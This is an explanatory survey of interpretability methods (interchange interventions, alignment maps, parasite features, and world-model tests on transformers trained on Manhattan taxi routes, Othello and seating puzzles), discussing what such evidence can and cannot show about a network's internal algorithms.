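| Run | *a* = *b* | *c* = *d* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 2, 3) | true | false | false |
| Source (4, 5, 6, 6) | false | true | false |
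| Base, with the first comparison from the source | false | false | true |

Both inputs give "false" on their own, so a network that outputs "true" after the swap can't be repeating either answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand in which the swap works on single neurons. Its first four hidden units compute ReLU(*a* − *b*), ReLU(*b* − *a*), ReLU(*c* − *d*) and ReLU(*d* − *c*). The first two are both 0 only when *a* = *b*. For the base above, the units hold 0, 0, 0, 1, and for the source 0, 1, 0, 0. Copying the source's first two values into the base gives 0, 1, 0, 1. This is the pattern for two unequal pairs, so the later units output "true".

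Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. On the equality task, guessing would score about 50%.

### Rotating the activations first

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that computes "and": it should output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units rotate the inputs by 20 degrees:

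$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8, which is correct for all four possible inputs. Suppose the experimenter uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replaces the base's first input value with the source's. The algorithm then outputs "true", but replacing $h_1$ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If the experimenter first rotates both activation vectors back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1) again. Replacing the first number and then undoing the rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network outputs "true". Replacing $h_1$ alone failed because the network stores the variable across both neurons.

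Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns a rotation like this one. It leaves the network and the algorithm unchanged, runs many pairs of base and source inputs, and adjusts the rotation so that, after the swaps, the network produces the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The rotation is the alignment map, the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables.

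They applied it to a trained three-layer network that solved the equality task perfectly. With 16 neurons in each layer and their largest intervention, the best accuracies were:

| What the algorithm computes before the last step | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Only the first comparison | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| A copy of *a* | 52% | 53% | 51% |

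The algorithms all solve the task, but the interventions clearly distinguish them. When Geiger and colleagues assigned the two comparisons to groups of neurons without a rotation, the best accuracy was 73%. They also tried to find the identity of *a* within the directions that held the first comparison, and did no better than chance. Those directions seem to encode the result of the comparison but not the objects being compared.

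This extra check matters because a perfect score can be misleading. In a second experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences differed by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Interventions on the supposed relation between the two words succeeded 100% of the time. But the directions they changed could be split almost perfectly into a separate representation of each word, so the network may have only stored the words there and not yet worked out how they were related.

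The accuracies in the table come from the same examples that Geiger and colleagues used to fit the rotation, which could inflate them. As a control, they ran the search on untrained networks. It found nothing in small ones, which supports the result for the trained network. However, accuracy rose above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Geiger and colleagues took this as a sign that the method cannot create new behaviour from random structure. It also suggests that, with a large enough hidden layer, the search can find directions that control the output as required even in an untrained network.

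### When the translation does the work

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example where a translation supplies a step that the system leaves out. Their circuit computes whether *a* = *b*, and it computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It never compares *c* with *d* on their own. But a translation can recover that comparison, because *c* = *d* exactly when the first comparison and the final answer agree. For (1, 1, 2, 3), the first comparison is true and the final answer is false, so *c* and *d* must differ. With this translation, the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm that compares both pairs. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether anyone would want to say so.

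Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a translation can go much further. Given any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention succeeds, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
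- at every layer, there is some activation vector that leads to each possible output;
- the network is deep and wide enough to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second condition, if one ignores numerical rounding. The third condition can fail in theory, but they think it usually holds in practice.

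The proof builds the map in stages, which the equality task can illustrate:

1. Give every input its own serial number, and let the map write that number into every coordinate of the translated activation vector. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, and anyone who knows the input can look up whether *a* = *b*.
2. Carry out the swap. The coordinate for the first comparison now holds the number of (4, 5, 6, 6), while the spare coordinate still holds the number of (1, 1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map can still assign any activation vector to it.
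3. Work out what the algorithm would answer for this mixture, which is "true". Choose an unused activation vector that the network turns into "true", and assign it to the mixture.

Repeating this for every mixture makes every intervention succeed, because the map already contains the answers. The network only needs a distinct activation vector for each input and some vectors that lead to each output. The same construction would work for the algorithm that copies *a*, so a perfect score with an unlimited map is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

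The theorem is therefore about the translation as well as the network. It doesn't show that the trained network lacks a definite algorithm, or that the 100% score with a rotation was an accident. That score is informative because a rotation cannot assign answers to mixtures one at a time.

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that simple accounts of implementing a computation were trivial because they put so few limits on how physical states map to computational ones. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, many people assumed that causal requirements would solve this. The theorem shows that these requirements are not enough if the map is unrestricted.

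### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether a map that exists in theory can also be learned from examples, using a reversible neural network as the alignment map. On the equality task, accuracy for the algorithm with both comparisons was nearly perfect in all three layers, whereas rotations had done badly in the third. Using the flexible map therefore loses the evidence about where the network holds the comparisons. Even on untrained networks, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy.

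For the algorithm that copies *a*, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Additional experiments suggested that the flexible map was too small for this algorithm, since the activations seemed to contain the identity of *a*. So in practice, the trained maps could not match every algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models of four sizes on indirect object identification. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two largest models learned the task. With flexible maps, interventions succeeded essentially 100% of the time on untrained models of every size.

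The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they don't solve the task. Their perfect scores also can't hold for every possible swap, because swapping in a value from the same sentence would leave the activations unchanged, and the model would still give its own answer, which is often wrong. On the swaps the experiment tested, the map must have supplied the ability the model lacked.

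Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, they can't learn much from finding a match.

### The older dispute about probes

Researchers had already met this problem with probes, since a powerful probe may itself learn the task, as Mitchell suspected of the non-linear probes of the Othello board. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. An experimenter assigns each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network had no reason to learn these labels, so a high score means the probe can memorise them. A probe is more convincing if it does well on the real task and badly on the control task.

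Interventions have the same problem as probes, because a flexible alignment map can also memorise. Results from the untrained models show that this happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers in the earlier dispute never agreed on a rule for choosing a probe.

Limiting the map may still leave more than one explanation. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out all the others. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it.

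This can happen in the equality task when each object is 0 or 1. The answer is then "true" whenever the number of 1s is even, so comparing *a* with *c* and *b* with *d* gives the same answers as comparing *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*. Suppose a network holds all four digits in separate neurons until its last step. Replacing the values of the neurons for *a* and *b* with those from another input has exactly the effect that one algorithm predicts for its first comparison, and doing the same for *a* and *c* has exactly the effect that the other predicts. Both algorithms pass every test without any rotation, although the network computes neither comparison before that last step.

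### Keeping the map linear

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, so on their account the choice of class is part of any claim that a network implements an algorithm. They say linear maps seem plausible because later parts of a system can easily use linearly available information. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to represent a causal variable non-linearly. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations, so allowing only linear maps would miss some real cases.

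Linear maps can also produce false positives, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed. Suppose one layer of a language model holds two numbers. The first, *g*, is −2 if the subject of the sentence is male and 2 if it is female, and nothing later in the model uses it. The second, *n*, determines the verb, which is "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so *n* is −1 for both. The alignment map replaces the two numbers with their sum and difference, and the experimenter swaps the sum:

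| Subject | *g* | *n* | Sum *g* + *n* | Difference *g* − *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| The woman | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| The man, with the woman's sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

After the swap, *n* is positive, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The intervention makes gender appear to control the number of the verb, but without the intervention the model doesn't use *g*. The map has connected a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They proved that a linear map can create one whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along the first direction, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions.

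They found such maps for this artificial rule in Pythia-1b. They also found one in Llama-3.1-8B for a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The model correctly adds 27 and 64 to get 91. If the experimenter replaces the carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is 0, the answer should become 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry with rotations, but adding a linear map on only two dimensions was enough to control it.

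But when Sutter and colleagues deleted those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the dimensions for addition, but not proof, because language models sometimes compensate for missing parts, as they acknowledge. Their maps of the two dimensions also suggest that the model doesn't use them. For a genuine feature (whether the subject is singular or plural), the activations for ordinary sentences already lay in the region that leads to the right verb form. For the carry, all the ordinary activations lay in a region where the answer didn't change, and only the swaps moved them out of it.

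### Complexity and new inputs

Another response is to report how accuracy depends on the complexity of the map. In their 2025 experiments, Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training. It began to learn indirect object identification after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, while one- and two-layer maps became perfect only later in training. Accuracy with a linear map rose roughly as the model itself improved, so the linear result looks more like a measurement of the model. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read it that way but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task too. There is also no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy would justify a more complex map.

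One can also require the map to work on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that generalisation and prediction are the most useful setting for these questions. The map in the proof is a lookup table, so it would be useless for a mixture that isn't in the table. The learned maps worked on sentences outside their training set, but failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. A requirement to generalise therefore has to specify how different the new inputs must be.

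Testing on new inputs would not reveal every false match. The map that connects gender to the verb would work for any new noun where *g* and *n* behaved the same way, and the parasite features in real models did well on held-out examples. Deleting the directions is a better test for such matches. A convincing claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore requires a restricted map, controls on untrained networks, success on substantially new inputs, and evidence that the network depends on the directions involved.

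### When training recovers the variables

Another approach is to ask when training would produce variables that need almost no translation. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) consider a world with *d* hidden variables, each equal to 1 or −1, and an invertible function that turns them into the network's input. They say a network learns the world model if its representation matches the hidden variables up to a simple transformation. Many representations that don't meet this definition fit the data equally well, so they also assume that the network is biased toward simple functions.

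Complexity here is measured by degree. Any function of variables that are 1 or −1 can be written as a sum of products, and its degree is the number of variables in the largest product. In the equality task with two possible objects, coded as 1 and −1, the product *ab* is 1 when *a* = *b* and −1 otherwise. The answer to the whole task is *abcd*, which has degree 4.

A network could instead compute the comparisons *u* = *ab* and *v* = *cd* first, and then the answer *uv*. The comparisons have degree 2 each. If the network also keeps *a* and *c*, which have degree 1 each, no information about the input is lost. The representation then has a total degree of 6, and computing *uv* from it adds 2, which makes 8. For this one task, the direct solution has a lower total degree, 4. But if the network must also compute *uv* + *u*, *uv* + *v* and *uv* + *u* + *v*, the total is 16 for four direct solutions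 and 6 + 4 × 2 = 14 with the shared representation. Training on several tasks can thus make it worthwhile to represent the comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. The tasks are random functions of the hidden variables, with simple functions drawn more often than they would be if all functions were equally likely. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the solution with the lowest total degree has a representation that holds each hidden variable in its own coordinate, though the order may differ and some signs may be flipped. A translation that can only reorder variables and flip signs is too simple to contain an algorithm. If all functions are equally likely, however, every representation that preserves the information gives the same total degree on average, and the guarantee no longer holds.

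The theorem assumes that training finds the solution with the lowest degree, which real training is not guaranteed to do. It also requires that the output of some tasks be the value of a hidden variable, though Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this requirement can often be dropped. The result also depends on the architecture, because functions that are simple in terms of the hidden variables may be hard for a particular network to build. For example, ordinary ReLU networks can fit a quadratic or cubic curve within the range of their training data but predict poorly outside it. In small experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the ReLU functions with ones that square their input or leave it unchanged, and the networks' predictions outside that range improved greatly.

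## Taxi routes in Manhattan: what the outputs show and what the internals show

Two groups compared the same network with the Manhattan street map and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on driving directions, tested their predictions, and concluded that none had recovered the map. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (preprint, September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found nearly every intersection and most of the streets in the activations of the most successful of these networks.

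### Three kinds of taxi ride

The New York City Taxi & Limousine Commission's records for 2014 give the points where each ride began and ended. Vafa and colleagues matched these points to a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each of which leads from one intersection to the next in one direction. They then generated the turns themselves, in three ways:

- **Shortest paths:** the shortest route from pickup to dropoff (2.9 million rides).
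- **Noisy shortest paths:** the shortest route after lengthening streets at random to imitate traffic, using 50 versions of the map (31 million rides).
- **Random walks:** random legal turns from a random starting point, for between 3 and 100 steps (91 million rides).

Each ride became a list of tokens: the origin, the destination, one of eight compass directions for every move, and a token that ends the ride. The tokens don't identify the intersections along the way, so a network has to combine the origin with the moves so far to work out where the taxi is.

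Vafa and colleagues trained a separate network on each dataset to predict the next token. The shortest-path network has 12 layers and 89 million parameters, and the other two have 48 layers and 1.5 billion. For origin-destination pairs not seen in training, the networks produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

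### Same state, same continuations

The tests that Vafa and colleagues devised come from a theorem that Myhill and Nerode proved in the 1950s. It defines states entirely by what can happen next. If $L$ is the set of legal sequences, two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ share a state exactly when they allow the same continuations:

$$s_1 \sim s_2 \iff \text{for every } x:\ (s_1x \in L \Leftrightarrow s_2x \in L)$$

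If this grouping produces finitely many groups, they are the states of the smallest automaton that accepts exactly the legal sequences.

Three two-way streets laid end to end form a road with corners P, Q, R and S from west to east. A driver starting at P can go east (E) or west (W) as long as the road continues. The histories EEW and EWE both end at Q, so the same sequences of moves can follow either one, and they share a state. The history EE ends at R. Q and R both allow E or W next, so a single move can't distinguish them, but two moves can. EE leads from Q to S, but from R the second E would run off the end of the road.

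The definition doesn't refer to a network's internals, so it can be applied to outputs. Networks rarely give any move a probability of exactly zero, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

The compression test compares two routes that end in the same state. On the small road, a tester would sample a continuation after EEW, such as EE, and check that the network also accepts it after EWE. In Manhattan, the state consists of the current intersection and the destination. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after one route, and the pair failed if the network gave any token in them a probability below 1% after the other route. The average pass rate is called compression precision.

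The distinction test compares routes that end in different states, such as Q and R. The continuation EE separates these two on the real map. Distinction recall is the share of such continuations that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Distinction precision is the share of the separations predicted by the network that also exist on the real map. A network that merged Q and R would have a recall of zero for this pair.

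In principle, testing next moves could be enough, because Vafa and colleagues prove that a network which accepts exactly the legal next moves after every history has recovered the whole automaton. But a network can be almost right about next moves without having almost recovered the automaton. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move on more than 99% of boards, yet its distinction recall is zero.

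### What the outputs showed

The table gives the results and two older measures: how often the top prediction is legal and how often a linear probe on the last layer finds the current intersection.

| Measure | Untrained | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is legal | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the intersection | 10% | 91% | 92% | 99% |
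| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, as every network made some mistakes. The random-walk network passed the compression test every time when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next token after each pair of routes, but only half the time when they compared complete continuations.

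Low distinction recall is weak evidence against the two networks trained on shortest paths. A driver who had a perfect map and always took the shortest route would almost never turn away from the destination, so a perfect predictor of that driver would give many legal turns a probability below 1% and miss many true distinctions.

The results also depend on the 1% threshold. The random-walk network's compression precision fell to 0.16 at a threshold of 10% and rose to 0.79 at 0.01%, where its distinction precision was 1.00 and recall 0.97. Distinction recall collapsed only at 0.0001%, to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues call every network's world model incoherent at any threshold, which is a harsh description of the random-walk network at 0.01%.

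The detour test measures how often a network produces valid rides when some of its turns are replaced. At each move, with a fixed probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's choice with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. With random replacements at 1% of moves, the share of valid rides from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%. At 10% of moves, it was 8%. The random-walk network's share was 97% with random replacements at half of its moves and 74% at three quarters. At three quarters, the share was 51% if the replacement was always the legal turn with the lowest probability under the network. Part of the difference between the two networks comes from training, since a detour puts the shortest-path network on a kind of route that was not in its training data.

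Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the routes implied. Their procedure keeps the real intersections and follows each route along real streets as far as it can. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the procedure adds a street in that direction, choosing its end point so that as many of the following moves as possible make sense. The map for the random-walk network contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

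As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed directions at random, at the network's own error rate. The map reconstructed from these altered routes was much closer to the real one than the map from the network's routes, so the network's errors were not independent random mistakes. But a driver with a perfect map could also produce routes that yield a distorted map, because a driver who was wrong about the taxi's position would make a whole series of turns that fit another part of the city.

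MIT's public account of the work, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), did not address that possibility. It described the model as giving near-perfect directions without having formed an accurate internal map.

### The same tests on Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to the two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained. The outputs mostly agree with what probes had found. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. Replacing half of its moves with other legal ones left at least 97% of its games valid. These results are good independent evidence that the network represents the board.

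The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Replacing 1% of its moves at random reduced valid games from 100% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced them to 5%. Recall is again hard to interpret, because good players avoid many legal moves, but the drop in valid games shows that the network performs poorly on games unlike those it trained on.

In a third setting, the researchers gave language models statements about the seating of three people, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The state is the set of arrangements that the statements still allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements allowed only one arrangement, yet its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the best compression score of the eight models, 0.53. Newer models have since replaced these. Unlike in the taxi-route test, the models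 reasoned in text before judging whether a further statement was possible, so the scores reflect mistakes in reasoning as well as any confusion about the state.

### Finding the intersections inside the network

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk network, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection, they averaged the residual-stream vectors from moments in training rides when the taxi was there. They then located the taxi on a new ride by finding the average closest to the current vector. This translation requires no training beyond taking averages, so it is far more restricted than the flexible alignment maps that can fit any algorithm. At layer 18, it was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

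They then tested whether the network uses this information, with an edit they call teleportation:

1. Choose two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the destination but in different directions.
2. Drive the taxi to X.
3. At layer 11, subtract the direction for X from the activations and add the direction for T. (An intersection's direction is its average minus the average over all intersections.)
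4. Check whether the network's next move is the one that leads from T to the destination.

On 200 scenes used to tune the edit, the network chose that move 93% of the time with the edit, 8% of the time with randomly chosen intersections in place of X and T, and never without an edit. Across all 24,877 suitable scenes, the edit worked in more than half the scenes for 94.0% of the 4,202 testable intersections.

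Beckmann and colleagues used two methods to check whether the network also represents the streets between intersections. First, they inserted an intersection's direction into the activations, gave the network a move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Second, they trained one linear probe for each compass direction to predict, from the activations during an ordinary ride, where that move would lead. At intersections left out of training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% with shuffled targets.

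The first method is closer to a causal test than the second, which is only a probe, but it is less dependable. In a smaller network, its top-five score fell from 59% to 32% during later training, while the probes' accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. Beckmann and colleagues suspect the score fell because their artificial set-up, which supplies only one earlier position, stopped resembling the network's normal input.

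The network uses its own earlier position estimates to find the current one. On rides of about 30 moves, removing position information from the activations at past moves reduced the accuracy of the current position reading from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping that information at only the last six moves gave 91.7%. Removing the activation directions for the moves themselves left accuracy at 99.0%. By contrast, the one-layer transformers trained on hidden Markov processes recomputed each belief from the tokens.

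### A compass for the destination

Reaching a destination requires information about where it is, as well as knowledge of the streets. Beckmann and colleagues found that two dimensions of the residual stream encode the direction from the taxi to its goal. The angle in the plane of these two dimensions gave the goal's direction with a median error of 18.1°.

Setting the compass to a chosen direction at every move made the taxi follow that direction over the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18.1°. Removing the plane reduced the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane had no effect.

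The network therefore has at least two separate mechanisms. The direction for the current intersection raises the scores of legal moves, and the compass determines which of those moves the network outputs. A test of whether the taxi arrives measures both at once.

### How a good map could produce bad routes

The network has a direction for each of 4,516 intersections in a residual stream of only 1,600 numbers, and 90% of the variation among these directions lies in 244 dimensions. The directions must therefore overlap, which is called superposition. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages 48°, while complete separation would require 90°.

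A signal for one intersection is then partly a signal for others. When the directions for two neighbouring intersections are 48° apart, a position signal of strength 400 along one also registers as about 267 along the other, leaving a gap of 133. If the signal weakens to 200, the gap shrinks to about 66. What Beckmann and colleagues call noise, meaning other activity along the intersection directions, is typically 50 or more and can close the smaller gap more easily.

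According to Beckmann and colleagues, this happens mainly in conditions that are rare in training. The routes used to reconstruct the map connected points that were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. The position signal drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides meet these conditions, compared with 5.4% in rides between the distant pairs. Of the distant-pair rides that ended in an illegal move, 57.4% did so under these conditions.

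The arrangement of the directions limits the damage. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes, so taking one for the other often produces a move that is legal anyway, and the earlier positions can then correct the mistake. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves and found that 91% were closer to their own group's average than to any other. That figure is somewhat flattering, because each average includes the intersection being tested. The single nearest neighbour has the same legal moves 61% of the time. (Whether networks merge such states altogether comes up with the planetary orbits.)

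They sorted the illegal moves on the distant pairs by what the activations contained:

| Activations just before the illegal move | Share |
|---|---|
| A wrong intersection is strongest, and its direction overlaps with the right one | 25% |
| A wrong intersection is strongest, with little overlap | 29% |
| The right intersection is strongest, but others still favour an illegal move | 24% |
| A signal for stopping appears late in the ride, with high noise | 16% |

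Removing the noise from the activations cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the category. In a separate experiment, pushing the activations towards a wrong intersection made the network choose an illegal move in up to 48% of cases, and all of those moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection. This is what one would expect if the network were applying a correct map in the wrong place.

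### What the compression test measured

The two papers conflict most directly over the compression test. Vafa and colleagues interpret a failed pair as two routes that the network doesn't represent as ending in the same state. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs, 94 of which failed. In all 146, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection.

They attribute the failures to the continuations, which can run for more than 80 moves when the destination is far away. Thirty continuations of that length contain about 2,500 tokens, and every token has to meet the threshold. To test this explanation, they kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The share of pairs that passed fell from 98.3% when the destination was at most four moves away to 16.7% when it was more than 60 moves away, although the intersections still decoded correctly in nearly every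 case. Illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand over the same range.

This is convincing evidence that the network can fail a pair without misrepresenting the taxi's position when the continuation begins. The network's predictions after the two routes still differ where they should agree according to the map, so this evidence doesn't make the scores wrong.

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should fix them. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues followed each ride on the true map and, after every move, added the direction for the correct intersection at layer 11.

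| Test | Before | With reinforcement | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant pairs: no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detours: reaches the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression: pair passes | 52.4% | 69.1% | 35% |

The detour test used the hardest condition, which forced the least likely legal turn three quarters of the time. The starting figure of 63.1% is higher than the 51% in the 2024 paper (standard error five percentage points). The repair is substantial for distant pairs, but most failures on the other two tests remain. A single addition at one layer is crude, so a better repair might do more. For now, the account explains the illegal moves better than it explains the overall detour and compression scores.

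### The networks with worse maps

Whether a network forms an accurate internal map depends heavily on its training data. In the network trained on shortest paths, only 12.7% of intersections were decoded correctly at least 90% of the time, compared with 17.1% in the network trained on noisy shortest paths. Teleportation worked in more than half the scenes for 14.9% and 16.9% of intersections, respectively. Both networks still had a working compass, with steering errors of 26° and 23°, so they can head towards a destination without a detailed map of the area in between.

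The low decoding figures are partly due to the method. In the shortest-path network, a trained probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, close to the 91% that Vafa and colleagues reported, while the nearest average identified it 53.9% of the time. But using the probe's directions to move the taxi succeeded in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the averages. The activations contain more information about position than the averages recover, but there is little evidence that the network uses this additional information.

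Training for longer seems to help the network use its map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained smaller networks on the random walks, with six passes through the data instead of one. Beckmann and colleagues found that the strongest intersection was wrong at 0.56% of steps in the smaller network with ordinary training, compared with 1.52% in TaxiGPT, although both networks encode nearly all intersections.

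Teoh and colleagues tried a second training task, in which a small additional network had to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from its current one and the next token. This rewards vectors that contain everything needed to continue. They report a compression score of 0.71 with this task and 0.65 without it. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the two networks, they got 0.56 and 0.52. Results also conflict on the simpler idea of training a network to predict several tokens at once. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that it improves compression in Manhattan, but Teoh and colleagues found no gain.

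Beckmann and colleagues trained one of the smaller networks again to see when each ability appeared. After 1,500 of 300,000 updates, the averages for 87% of intersections gave the exact set of legal moves, but only 8.8% of intersections met the decoding mark. The network learned what kind of intersection the taxi was at before it learned which one. The run also exposed a weakness in the compression test, which a network can pass by accepting the same wrong continuations after both routes. After 200 updates, the network scored 0.40 on this test, although only 1.8% of rides avoided illegal moves.

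### Does an unreliable map count?

The case that TaxiGPT has recovered the map is strong if "the map" means the intersections and the streets between them. Simple averages reveal the state, edits change the next move as the map predicts, and many errors become less likely when researchers clean up the position signal. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this satisfies two conditions from the philosophy of representation: the network's internal structure corresponds to the city's, and the network uses that correspondence. On this view, finding one's place is a separate ability, so the network can lose its place and still have an accurate map, just as a person can get lost while holding one.

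But the 2025 paper by Vafa, Chang and colleagues also includes the state map in its definition of a world model, and that map fails when TaxiGPT's activations represent the wrong intersection after a long ride. The 2024 paper's definition of recovery is stricter still, requiring the correct set of continuations after every legal history. The network has not recovered the world model by that standard, wherever in its layers the error arises. Beckmann and colleagues would rather ask which abilities a network has and when they work together than whether it has a world model. This makes the disagreement clearer, but anyone relying on the routes still needs to know how often they fail.

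The answer also depends on what the network is for. Vafa and colleagues started from the possibility of getting a street map by training a network on rides instead of surveying the city. Beckmann and colleagues used the true map to label the activations, so they haven't shown that anyone could extract the map without already having it. Their good results also come from networks trained on random walks. Real taxi routes are probably much closer to shortest paths, and the internals of networks trained on shortest paths give little reason to change the conclusion drawn from the outputs.

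## Planetary orbits and a walk on a line: testing a network by what it learns next

Both groups that studied the taxi networks examined them on the task they were trained for, predicting the next turn. Developers also adapt foundation models to other tasks, and a network that represents a map might ignore it when retrained to estimate fares. The inductive bias probe, which Vafa and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests for this by adapting a network to many small tasks and examining what it learns from each.

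### Comparing functions with functions

Suppose someone trains a network to label walks on the five-position line, using two examples in which R has the label 1 and RR has the label 0. These examples don't determine the label of R⊥. A learner that groups walks by position will answer 1, because R and R⊥ both end at position 2. A learner that groups them by length will answer 0, because RR and R⊥ both have two moves. A learner's tendency to choose one answer over another when the examples allow both is its inductive bias.

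The idea behind the probe comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Loosely, if any function could have produced the data, no learning algorithm does better than another on average, so each algorithm is better for some functions and worse for others. A world model also favours some functions, namely those that depend only on the state. The network and the world model can therefore be compared by the functions each favours.

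For a world model with a finite list of states, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Draw 100 inputs, label each one according to its state, and fine-tune a copy of the network on them.
3. Record that copy's predictions on other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies, and compare their predictions for pairs of inputs.

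Nobody marks the predictions as right or wrong, because the examples may leave several acceptable ways to label the rest. What matters is whether inputs in the same state get the same prediction. This invented example shows four copies and three walks:

| Copy | R (position 2) | R⊥ (position 2) | RR (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

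The inductive bias towards respecting state, or R-IB, is the share of same-state pairs with equal predictions. R and R⊥ agree in three of the four copies, so R-IB is 0.75. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state, or D-IB, is the share of different-state pairs with unequal predictions. RR differs from R once and from R⊥ twice, which is three out of eight comparisons, so D-IB is 0.375. In symbols, with $\widehat{m}_D$ for the function that the network learns from dataset $D$:

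$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\widehat{m}_D(x) = \widehat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\widehat{m}_D(x) = \widehat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

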